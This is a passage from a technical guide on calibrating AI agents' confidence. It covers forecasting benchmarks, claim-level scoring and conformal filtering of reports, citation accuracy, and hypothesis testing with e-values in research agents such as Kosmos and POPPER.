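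A builder can automatically generate forecasting questions that resemble a client's. Questions that resolve soon provide labels quickly, but calibration on events due tomorrow may not hold for events due next year. The builder should fit a separate calibration for each time horizon once enough of its questions have resolved, and have a person check a random sample of the resolutions.

### How agents compare with superforecasters and markets

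Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up with them on the institute's benchmark. Superforecasters were still ahead on a leaderboard from 20 April 2026 that Murphy reproduces. Their median forecast led the best agent by 70.9 to 67.9 on a version of the Brier Index adjusted for difficulty, and by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions.

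The comparison is indirect, so the result depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, from a company that develops a forecasting model, notes that the human panel answered different questions, the last of them in 2024. Also in July, Alexander estimated in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best agents were still slightly behind top professional forecasters and would catch up in about six months.

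Alur and colleagues had earlier claimed parity with superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.108 compared with the superforecasters' 0.111 on the same questions. But this comparison was a backtest, and the review *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that their live test covered only 64 markets and included no superforecasters.

It is less clear whether agents add anything to market prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price they had received. None beat it by more than chance would explain, given how many forecasters there were. The two that came closest were an agent from the company Cassi and the superforecasters' median. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Good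 Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but it attributes the figure to the Forecasting Research Institute. *Not So Fast* also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market without beating it.

Other live tests rank agents differently. FutureX collects new questions each week from 195 websites, including questions whose answers are rankings or exact figures. Over three weeks in September 2026, Chai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2.6 got 84.7% of the simplest questions right, compared with 82.9% and 81.1% for the two versions of DeepForecaster. Kimi-K2.6's lead over the better version is about one question.

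Most of a client's questions will have no market price to copy or beat. The closest evidence for these is BLF's 4.5-point gain over base rates on dataset questions. But dataset questions, such as those about a stock price or a temperature, come with a long record of past values, which a question about a client's largest customer usually lacks.

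## Long reports with a confidence for each claim

A report makes many claims, so a single score for the whole report is of little use. Suppose a report makes twenty independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. On average it will contain one error (20 × 0.05), and the chance that it contains none is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Raising that chance to 90% would require each claim to be 99.5% likely to be right. A gate given the 95% figure would probably release the report, while one given the 36% figure would hold it back. Neither figure would help a reviewer find the claims most likely to be wrong.

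As with the steps of a run, the chance of no errors would be higher if the claims tended to be right or wrong together, but the expected number of errors would still be one.

Scoring each claim helps when the scores differ. Suppose fifteen of the twenty claims each have a 99% chance of being right and the other five each have an 83% chance. The average is still 95%, but those five claims account for 0.85 of the one expected error. At $4 per review, checking them costs $20, compared with $80 for all twenty. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, argue for scoring at this level because a long response can mix accurate and inaccurate claims. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations From Large Language Models*, instead judge each response as a whole but allow it to be partly correct. A partial score describes a mixed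 report better than "right" or "wrong", but it doesn't show where the errors are.

### Five claims through the procedure

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes most of the pipeline a harness needs. One model splits the text into short claims, and a verifier checks each claim using another model, retrieved documents or a web search. The harness converts each result into a score and recalibrates it with temperature or Platt scaling. It can then accept or reject the response, look for more evidence on doubtful claims, or ask a person to decide. For a report, the harness also needs to be able to soften individual claims and then do a final rewrite.

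Suppose a market report contains this paragraph about a fictional company:

> Northfield's revenue fell 12% in the third quarter, to $44 million. Two of its largest customers left in June. They had provided 15% of its revenue. Their departure caused most of the fall. No competitor lost revenue over the same period.

| Claim | Evidence | Chance of being right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Revenue fell 12%, to $44 million | The company's filing gives both figures | 97% | Keep |
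| 2. Two of the largest customers left in June | One article in the trade press | 85% | Check |
| 3. They had provided 15% of revenue | An analyst's estimate of 10% to 15% | 45% | Make less specific |
| 4. Their departure caused most of the fall | Inference from the other claims | 60% | Hedge |
| 5. No competitor lost revenue | The cited page covers the previous year | 25% | Delete |

With the amounts used earlier ($10 gained from a right claim, $40 lost from a wrong one and $4 for a review), the harness should release claims above 90%, review those from 40% to 90%, and drop the rest. It therefore releases claim 1, drops claim 5, and sends claim 2 to a reviewer, who finds a notice from the company that confirms it.

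Reviewing claim 3 would be worth only 0.45 × $10 − $4 = $0.50. The agent can instead write that the customers had provided "at least a tenth" of revenue, which has a 92% chance of being right. Even if this vaguer claim is worth only $6 to the client, releasing it is worth 0.92 × $6 − 0.08 × $40 = $2.32.

Claim 4 also falls in the review band, but no available document settles the cause, so the harness gives the claim a probability. Claim 4 can be true only if claim 2 is, so the reviewer's confirmation of claim 2 raises the probability of claim 4 from 60% to 0.60/0.85, or 71%. If the reviewer had found claim 2 to be false, the harness would have had to remove claim 4 as well. The harness therefore needs to record which claims depend on which.

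The rewritten paragraph is:

> Northfield's revenue fell 12% in the third quarter, to $44 million. Two of its largest customers, which had provided at least a tenth of its revenue, left in June. There is about a 70% chance that their departure caused most of the decline.

The original paragraph had 1.88 expected errors. The new one has about 0.11 among the claims it states outright. It still supports the conclusion because a tenth of the previous $50 million is $5 million, most of the $6 million fall. If the agent had written only that the customers provided "some" revenue, the claim would almost certainly have been true, but it would not have supported the conclusion.

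### What splitting loses

A claim can change meaning when a model extracts it from its paragraph. "According to a competitor, two customers left" may become "two customers left", and "if the dollar stays strong, revenue will fall" may become "revenue will fall". The claim-level pipeline requires self-contained claims of at most 15 words, with pronouns replaced by names. Replacing pronouns makes clear who or what a claim refers to, but the word limit could lead the model to cut conditions. The harness should store the original sentence with each claim and show both to the verifier.

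The splitter also affects the statistics, because it could count Northfield's 12% fall and its $44 million revenue as one claim or two. A report full of easy details will have a higher share of correct claims than one with a few difficult findings, so a builder should use the same splitter when comparing two versions of an agent.

### Whether the cited page supports the claim

A citation is usually the first evidence for a claim in a report. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested how far readers can rely on citations. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. They then fetched the cited pages and used a model to judge whether each page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim's facts.

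| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more searching, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts from different sources when they have more to combine. At least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who clicks a link and skims the page will usually find nothing wrong.

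These figures may be too pessimistic because the parser applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the agent may not have meant it to cover. Other definitions give different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 expert-written research tasks, ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, DRACO, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Builders should measure how often citations support the claims in their own agent's reports, and have experts check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

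A claim can be true even if the source cited for it doesn't support it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced failures through three open-source systems in which several agents search, take notes and write. On 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The researchers then compared each agent's output with its inputs to find where the error began, and separated claims that the inputs did not support (hallucinations) from claims with missing or incomplete citations.

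Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 11% in MS-Agent's and 95% in TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of the original source. A harness could fix this by following the notes back to the source. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a source that did not contain it. In that case, the harness should search again or delete the statistic.

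Agents that summarised one document at a time made far fewer errors than those that combined several. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the excerpts taken from single pages had lost necessary context, while 71% of the sampled sentences in the researcher agent's notes contained an error. The harness should therefore save the exact passage when the agent first reads it and give it to the writer and the verifier.

Hirsch and colleagues tried this in AI-Q by replacing the notes with excerpts. On 50 tasks, the share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and an instruction not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be due to chance. The model judge matched the humans' final labels on only 76% of 50 sentences, although the humans disagreed with each other on some of them.

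### How well scores rank the claims in one report

Few studies have directly tested the calibration of deep-research agents. *DualStake* (2026) notes that existing work mostly measures confidence after the final answer, and it asks for confidence during retrieval as well. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) divides a report into smaller questions and has a trained search model answer each one with a confidence score. It tested calibration on a benchmark of search questions, not on claims in finished reports. The model's normalised calibration error was 0.34, the best of the seven models tested, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet. An error this large means its scores still need recalibration.

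Many methods for scoring short answers also work poorly on long text, according to *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026). One family of methods designed for long text generates several more responses and measures how many of them imply each sentence or claim in the original response. This adapts the idea behind semantic entropy to individual claims.

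Testing such methods is difficult because the labels on claims are themselves unreliable. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoid this problem with a benchmark called SALT. Its main analysis uses six generated tasks, each with one exact long answer:

- multiplying two matrices
- computing a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of another
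- predicting the output of a Python function
- deducing the truth values of logical variables
- replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement
- listing all the words of one category in a passage

A program can label each small unit of the answer, such as a matrix entry, and each larger unit, such as a row. More than 50 models were tested this way.

Confidence scores ranked rows and other large units much better than small ones. Among small units within the same answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. A harness has to make this kind of comparison to find the wrong claim in a report. If the same holds for reports, a score may identify a doubtful paragraph but not the doubtful sentence in it, so the harness should send the whole paragraph to the reviewer.

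Compared with matching models that did not reason, reasoning models got 78% more units correct and had 61% lower ECE, but their AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct units above incorrect ones, was 23% lower. For example, a 23% drop would take an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.54. The researchers found that ECE improved because accuracy was higher, with no clear sign that the models had become better at judging their own answers.

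SALT also shows how early errors spread. When 15% of the earlier units in an answer were wrong, the next unit was right only about half the time. This could be partly because hard problems produce errors throughout, so the researchers changed earlier units in the DNA task and had the models continue. Adding errors lowered later accuracy more than correcting errors raised it. A report harness can limit the spread of errors by checking the claims in one section before the agent uses them in the next.

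These results may not fully apply to real reports. SALT's tasks involve no web sources, conflicting evidence or judgement about what to include. They also accept only one wording, which may help explain why token probabilities beat stated confidence on SALT. SALT also matches units by position, so if a model omits one letter of a DNA sequence, most of the letters after it count as wrong.

Amit and colleagues compared how methods ranked on SALT and on other benchmarks. For rows and other large units, the rank correlation with results on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. Agreement with the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro was weak. Since the rankings carry over only partly even to other problems with exact answers, a builder should use SALT to rule out weak scoring methods and choose among the rest by testing them on audited reports.

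### Deleting claims with a guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a way to choose the deletion threshold directly from labelled texts. Their method applies the general conformal approach to text by counting a response as a failure if any claim left in it is false. For each labelled response i, let rᵢ be the highest score that any false claim received, or 0 if it contains no false claims. With n labelled responses and a permitted failure rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest of these values, where

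k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The harness then keeps only claims that score above the threshold.

Suppose experts label every claim in nine paragraphs, and the highest-scoring false claims have these scores:

0, 35%, 42%, 50%, 58%, 63%, 71%, 78%, 91%.

For an 80% chance of no false claims, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 78%. Eight of the nine paragraphs would then contain no false claims. In the original Northfield paragraph, the harness would keep claims 1 and 2 and delete the rest. For a 90% chance, the threshold would be 91% and only claim 1 would remain. For a 95% chance, k would round up to 10, which is more than the nine paragraphs available, so the harness would have to delete everything. That target needs at least 19 labelled paragraphs.

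The guarantee is that a new paragraph has at least the chosen probability of containing no false claims. Like other conformal guarantees, it assumes exchangeable cases and holds only on average, so better results on easy paragraphs can offset worse results on hard ones. It also applies only to the unit the experts labelled, so a report with ten paragraphs, each filtered at 80%, could still have two paragraphs with false claims on average. To cover whole reports, the builder has to label whole reports, and the threshold will be higher because a longer text has more chances to contain a false claim with a high score.

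Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 hand-labelled responses from each of three datasets. The best practical way to score a claim was to count how often it appeared in five further responses. For short biographies, only about a quarter to a third of the original responses had no false claims, and raising that share to 80% meant deleting about half of the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 points, to above 90%. They counted subjective claims as correct, so the guarantee does not cover bad opinions.

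Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the success rate matched the target on average but had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Some of that variation is unavoidable with only 25 responses in each test half, but a builder with a similarly small audit should still not expect exactly 80%.

The guarantee also holds only if the model combines the remaining claims without adding or removing any. A model that joins two sentences with "because" adds a claim about cause, so the harness should split the rewritten text into claims again and check that each one matches a claim it approved.

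Later work has found that the guarantee can be easy to meet and of little use, because an empty response counts as correct. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) filtered answers based on reference documents and found that high targets often left nothing useful. They therefore also measured how often any text remained and whether it still contained enough to answer the question. The guarantee did not hold reliably when the questions differed from the labelled ones or when they added distracting material. Small models that check whether a document implies a claim did at least as well as a language model asked for a score, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

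*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the filter to answers that draw on several rounds of retrieval, which are closer to deep-research reports. It measures the same trade-off between reliability and the amount of text retained. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) aims to suit the threshold to each prompt, so that good results on easy topics do not offset poor results on hard ones. This required 300 long responses in each of eight categories, with GPT-4o labelling the claims. Few builders could pay experts to label that many responses, and a guarantee based on GPT-4o's labels covers only whether GPT-4o would judge the claims correct.

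### Making a claim less specific

Filtering can also leave sentences that no longer form an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes that Mohri and Hashimoto treat a text as correct if each of its claims is true separately. After the 80% filter, only two claims remain in the Northfield paragraph, that revenue fell and that two customers left. Both are probably true, but many readers will assume that one event caused the other, which is a claim the harness deleted as too uncertain.

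*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes replacing an uncertain claim with a less specific one that is more likely to be right, as the harness did with "at least a tenth". *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which applies a similar idea to agents, reports that this can work better than deleting uncertain claims in long text. If the harness scores each version of a claim only by its probability of being right, "the customers had provided some revenue" will always beat a useful figure. The builder can avoid this by also giving each version a value to the client, as in the $6 calculation.

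### Hedges and the forecasts readers make from them

A harness can assign a claim a calibrated confidence of 70% and still mislead the reader by calling the claim "very likely". *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore judges hedged text by the forecasts that readers make after reading it. A model is linguistically calibrated for a reader if that reader's forecasts are calibrated, so that answers the reader gives a 70% chance are right 70% of the time. The same wording can therefore be calibrated for an analyst but mislead the analyst's client.

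Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. They first sampled many responses to the same request and had another model merge them into one paragraph, with hedges that reflected how often each claim appeared. Llama learned to imitate these paragraphs. In the second stage, it wrote a paragraph, a reader used the paragraph to forecast the answer to a related question, and Llama received the reward

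R = ln f(y),

where f(y) is the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer y. If the text leads the reader to give the correct answer 70%, the reward is −0.36. If it leads the reader to put 99% on a wrong answer and only 1% on the correct one, the reward is −4.6. Confident errors therefore cost the model far more than honest doubt.

In tests with human and model readers, the trained model was about as accurate as versions of Llama trained only to be factual, and much better calibrated. The improvement carried over to scientific questions, biomedical questions and biographies, none of which were part of its training.

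Later research has focused more on what models write than on how people read it. *UNCLE* (2025) tests whether models express uncertainty accurately by pairing long responses with short questions that have known answers. There seems to be little newer evidence on whether readers interpret a model's hedges as intended. For now, it is safer to print the confidence as a number next to the claim, as in "about a 70% chance".

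A builder who prefers words to percentages can test how the people who will use the reports interpret them. Suppose 70% of the audited claims marked "probably" turn out to be right, but readers give those claims an 85% chance on average. The harness is calibrated, but its wording makes readers overconfident by 15 points. The builder could choose a weaker word for that range and repeat the test.

### Errors that belong to no claim

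Suppose Northfield had also sold a division in July that brought in $4 million a quarter, and the report didn't mention it. The sale would account for most of the $6 million fall. Claims 1 and 2 would still be right, and no confidence score could reveal the omission, because the agent scores only the claims it writes. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) requires a good report to be complete and consistent across its sources as well as factually grounded, but only factual grounding can be judged one claim at a time.

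Deleting low-scoring claims can also create omissions. If the draft had included "Northfield may have sold a division in July" and the harness deleted it for scoring 35%, the remaining paragraph would be more misleading than the draft. The harness should therefore send claims that would weaken the report's conclusion to a reviewer, or keep them with a hedge, even when their scores are low.

A bad synthesis is easier to catch if the agent has to write it down as a claim. For a claim such as "Their departure caused most of the fall", a second agent can search for other explanations before the harness gives the claim its own probability. The harness can also compare the draft with a list, written before the research begins, of questions the report should answer.

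Two agents that research the same topic separately can give a rough estimate of how many important facts both missed. Suppose one finds 12 important facts, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second agent found two-thirds of the first agent's facts. If its 10 facts are also two-thirds of all the important facts, there are about 15 in total. The two lists contain 14 different facts, so about one is missing. The number missing is probably higher, because models tend to miss the same things.

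## Research agents that must choose which findings to act on

A laboratory can lose months of work by acting on a wrong finding from a research agent. Suppose an agent searches the literature and a public dataset and concludes that an existing drug would slow the growth of a certain tumour by blocking a protein the tumour needs. Anyone who acts on this conclusion has to trust five things, and the harness can only partly check each one.

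| What the agent produces | Example | Partial check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature claim | An earlier paper found that the drug blocks the protein | Open the paper and look for replications | Whether the original result was right |
| Analysis | Tumours with more of the protein grow faster | Rerun the code and repeat the analysis on held-out data | Whether the method suits the question, and whether something else drives both |
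| Hypothesis | The protein speeds up growth, so blocking it will help | Test several consequences of the hypothesis | Rival explanations with the same consequences |
| Predicted result | The drug will cut cell growth by at least 30% in three days | Run the experiment | Whether the same happens in animals or patients |
| Interpretation | The drug is worth a clinical trial | Ask experts, and repeat the work elsewhere | Most of it, until the trial |

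A formal proof is a stronger check than any of these, but few fields outside mathematics allow one. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes a knot theory project in which neural networks found patterns and mathematicians then proved the theorems those patterns suggested. Nobody had to understand how the networks had found the patterns. However, even a proof doesn't establish that the theorem answers the question the researcher meant to ask.

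Claims from the literature need caution even when their citations check out. Mo cites a 2015 project in which only 36% of psychology studies replicated with statistically significant results. Predicted results are the easiest to calibrate because they resolve like forecast questions, as long as the agent writes down the prediction and its threshold before the experiment.

### Accuracy by type of finding

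Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, shows how much reliability can differ between these types. A scientist gives it a goal and a dataset, and it runs data-analysis and literature agents in parallel for up to 12 hours, storing their results in a shared record. Each statement in its final reports cites a paper or the code that produced it.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) audited their system, Kosmos, by asking scientists to mark 102 statements from three of its reports as supported or refuted. The scientists did not see Kosmos's code or sources, so they had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or literature search. They marked 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis as supported, along with 82.1% of those based on the literature and 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together.

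The percentages correspond to 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 statements, the last figure is rough (95% interval about 36% to 77%), but the gap between analysis and interpretation is probably real. A harness that gave every statement the overall rate of 79.4% would be about 20 points too confident in the interpretations, the statements a laboratory is most likely to act on.

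In one run, Kosmos drew an unsound interpretation from a sound analysis. It studied chemical changes in the brains of cooled mice, and its estimates almost exactly matched those of the researchers who had collected the data. Both concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos then tried to rule out the possibility that the brain was also making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues note that this couldn't be determined from the data, which recorded the amount of each chemical at one moment and not the rate at which the brain produced it. Rerunning the code would not have revealed the problem, because it would have reproduced the same numbers.

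### Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

When an agent's code crashes, the harness can detect that something is wrong without checking the results. If the agent fixes its own crashes, this signal disappears, and the corrected code may still be wrong. *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou et al., 2026) measured how often this happens. Six language models wrote code for seven analyses of simulated rivers and land surfaces, in 168 runs. On the first attempt, 111 runs crashed, 21 were visibly wrong, 27 produced plausible but wrong results, which the paper calls silent failures, and 9 succeeded.

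The models then had up to three rounds to debug their own code. This got 61 of the crashed runs to finish, but 39 of those became silent failures. The silent-failure rate rose from 16% to about 40%, while the success rate stayed at about 5%. The share of plausible results that were right fell from 25% (9 of 36) to about 12%.

Models did much better when they could only combine tools from a tested library, with 137 of 168 first attempts succeeding and 8 failing silently. The study is still under review, and one referee questioned the comparison. A run counted as successful only if its output matched the reference exactly, so some "silent failures" may have been valid alternatives. It was also unclear whether the models writing their own code could use the same library, and the reference results may share errors with the tools.

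Even if the true rate is well below 40%, a harness shouldn't treat code that runs as evidence that the analysis is right. It can record the number of debugging rounds and pass it to the calibrator. It can also run the finished code on data altered so that the right answer is known. For example, the builder can add 10% to the river flow in one copy of the data and shuffle the dates in another. Code meant to detect trends should find the change in the first copy and no trend in the second.

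### Conclusions that do not depend on the data

An agent can also run correct code and then ignore the result. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this with 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. They altered copies of each dataset, either removing the evidence for the right answer or reversing it to support another answer. In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies a certain type of cell, but the researchers had deleted that gene from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing and still chose it, calling it "the only option left".

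Three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the original data and 83% with no data. Accuracy was 41% under a stricter measure, in which a correct answer counted only if the agent also changed or qualified it when the evidence was removed and switched when the evidence was reversed. Agents followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept their original answer in 30%. In most of the runs where they kept it, they never mentioned a conflict with established biology, which might have been a reasonable ground for distrusting the data.

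Prior knowledge seems to explain much of this. Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code for the ten questions about particular genes.

| Ten questions about genes | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Correct and responsive to both changes | 39% | 69% |

Accuracy with the original data barely changed, so the agents could analyse the data well without a remembered answer. This matters more in real research, where the remembered answer is the expected finding and the agent's task is to notice when the data contradict it. A harness can have the agent analyse coded data first and record the result. It can then reveal the names and have the agent combine the result with what it knows, in a separate step that a reviewer can inspect.

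Two simpler measures also helped. The first, adding the option "the provided data are insufficient", more than halved the credit agents earned for answers whose evidence was missing, without lowering accuracy on intact data. The second was asking agents whether the data supported their answer. After a reversal, only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer claimed full support, compared with 84% of those that followed the data. A harness should therefore include this question alongside its request for a confidence score.

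Model judges given the original answer key almost always scored a run that followed the reversed data below one that ignored it. Asking them to grade whether the answer followed from the data largely corrected this for reversed evidence, but they still missed some cases where the evidence was missing.

Agents also neglect evidence they have gathered themselves. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 25,000 runs on tasks ranging from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions in a solution. In a sample of these runs, a model labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment. In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent got a result and carried on without using it. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%, and tested one hypothesis in several independent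 ways in only 7%.

Ignoring a result is not always harmful. The rate at which agents ignored results was highest, at 82%, in routine workflows, where the best agents often succeeded. It was 60% in tasks that required testing hypotheses, where even the best agents did much worse.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around the model cannot fix these habits, because the choice of scaffold explained only 1.5% of the variance their statistical model accounted for, compared with 41.4% for the language model's reasoning ability. But they compared only two scaffolds, which differed in how the model expressed its actions. Neither made the agent keep a belief state or blocked untested conclusions. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer the strongest. A more serious warning for builders is that, on the harder tasks, giving agents the first steps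 of a successful run did not help until they had almost the whole run.

Many AI-scientist systems don't record beliefs. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), current systems usually score hypotheses with task-specific rules instead of updating probabilities across rival explanations. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a protocol that makes the agent record each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and change in belief. In its results, evidence did not overturn the hypotheses that agents had rated highly at the start. This could mean that the hypotheses deserved their ratings or that the agents tested them too gently. A builder could find out which by giving the agent a plausible hypothesis that the data contradict and seeing whether the agent's tests reject it.

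### When good predictions hide a wrong mechanism

A false explanation can also pass a test on held-out data. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave agents observations from simulated worlds with slightly altered physical laws. In one, gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. Chauhan then tested whether the agent's equation predicted new motion and, separately, whether it matched the true law.

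All five equations from the trials with altered drag predicted well enough to pass, but only one matched the law. One agent estimated the exponent at about 1.54, close to the true value of 1.6, and then reported ordinary linear drag because it was simpler. With altered gravity, four of the five equations had the right exponent but only one passed the prediction test, perhaps because small errors built up over many orbits. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, and only two of those used familiar laws, so the study can't yet show that prior knowledge caused the errors. The results do show that the harness needs two probabilities, one that the equation predicts well under tested conditions and another that it describes the mechanism, which a laboratory needs in order to use the finding under new conditions.

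### Testing a hypothesis with e-values

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that agents should mainly search for ways in which a claim could fail, because they can produce persuasive analyses so easily. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, which applies this idea with a limit on errors. One agent designs a test and another carries it out. The system tries to refute the null hypothesis, which states that there is no effect, rather than the original one. If it succeeds, it accepts the original hypothesis.

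Each test produces a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Combining p-values is difficult when the agent chooses each test in light of earlier results and can stop whenever it likes. POPPER therefore converts each p-value into an e-value:

e = κ × p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.5, this is e = 0.5/√p. An e-value is like the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the average payout is at most $1, here because the integral of 0.5/√p from 0 to 1 equals 1. Reinvesting the winnings in further bets multiplies the e-values, and their product also averages at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 and, more generally, at most a probability α of reaching 1/α. A stronger version of this result gives the same bound for an agent that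 checks the product after every test and stops as soon as it reaches the threshold.

Suppose the agent tests the null hypothesis that the protein has no effect on the growth of the tumour.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells grow more slowly with the protein's gene switched off | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tumours without the gene are smaller in mice | 0.01 | 5 | 12.5 |
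| Patients whose tumours contain less of the protein live longer | 0.0625 | 2 | 25 |

The product passes 20 after the third test, so the harness would accept the hypothesis. This conclusion is valid only under three conditions:

- If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test must be true as well.
- Each p-value must be valid given everything the agent has already seen, so the agent has to fix the test before looking at the data for it.
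- The decision to stop may depend only on results obtained so far.

The third test doesn't meet the first condition. Doctors may find tumours earlier when they contain less of the protein, and those patients would then live longer even if the protein had no effect on growth. Without this test, the product is only 12.5, short of the required 20. Using several tests doesn't protect against this mistake, because a single large study of an irrelevant association could produce a tiny p-value and push the product past 20.

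A similar problem can affect one of POPPER's own examples, about whether the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune signal called interleukin-2. One test checked whether ZAP70's activity rises and falls with that of interleukin-2-related genes across tissues. They might rise and fall together just because the same immune cells use both.

The second condition fails if an agent analyses the same data in five ways and reports the smallest p-value. With five independent analyses and no real effect, that p-value is below 0.01 about 5% of the time. POPPER tries to prevent this by showing the design agent only the names of tables and columns. The theory also requires that the model's training did not depend on the data, which is hard to ensure for public databases that many papers have discussed.

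The harness should also count abandoned tests. In the ZAP70 example, three tests gave p-values of 1.0, 0.0088 and 0.00047, and another gave no result. The reported product of the e-values, 30.78, fits the formula only if the missing result counted as a p-value of 1, which halves the product. This rule is sensible because 0.5 is the lowest possible e-value, so an agent cannot help its hypothesis by dropping a test that is going badly.

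### How well POPPER works

Huang and colleagues tested the system with an error limit of 10%, so the product had to reach 10 for it to accept a hypothesis. They used 86 published findings from six fields (DiscoveryBench) and two sets of hypotheses about genes that regulate immune signals. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. The table shows how often each method accepted a hypothesis.

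| | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER, false hypotheses | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER, true hypotheses (power) | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| Without the relevance check, false hypotheses | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values, false hypotheses | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

The relevance check is a model that discards tests that don't follow from the main hypothesis. Removing it roughly quadrupled the error rate on interleukin-2. The check was more lenient than human raters, rating 85% of a sample of 90 tests as strongly relevant, while they passed 77%. The most common causes of the failures the researchers examined were misread p-values (36%), ineffective tests (28%) and tests that did not follow from the hypothesis (17%). Whether POPPER stays within its error limit also depends on the model it runs on. With Claude Haiku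 3.5, it accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses.

These error rates would probably be higher in real research. Shuffling a dataset's columns destroys indirect associations along with direct ones, so the test can't measure how often POPPER would mistake a correlation for a cause. On the interleukin-2 task, nine human experts had error rates and power similar to POPPER's and took almost ten times as long, but the sample was too small to show that POPPER matches them.

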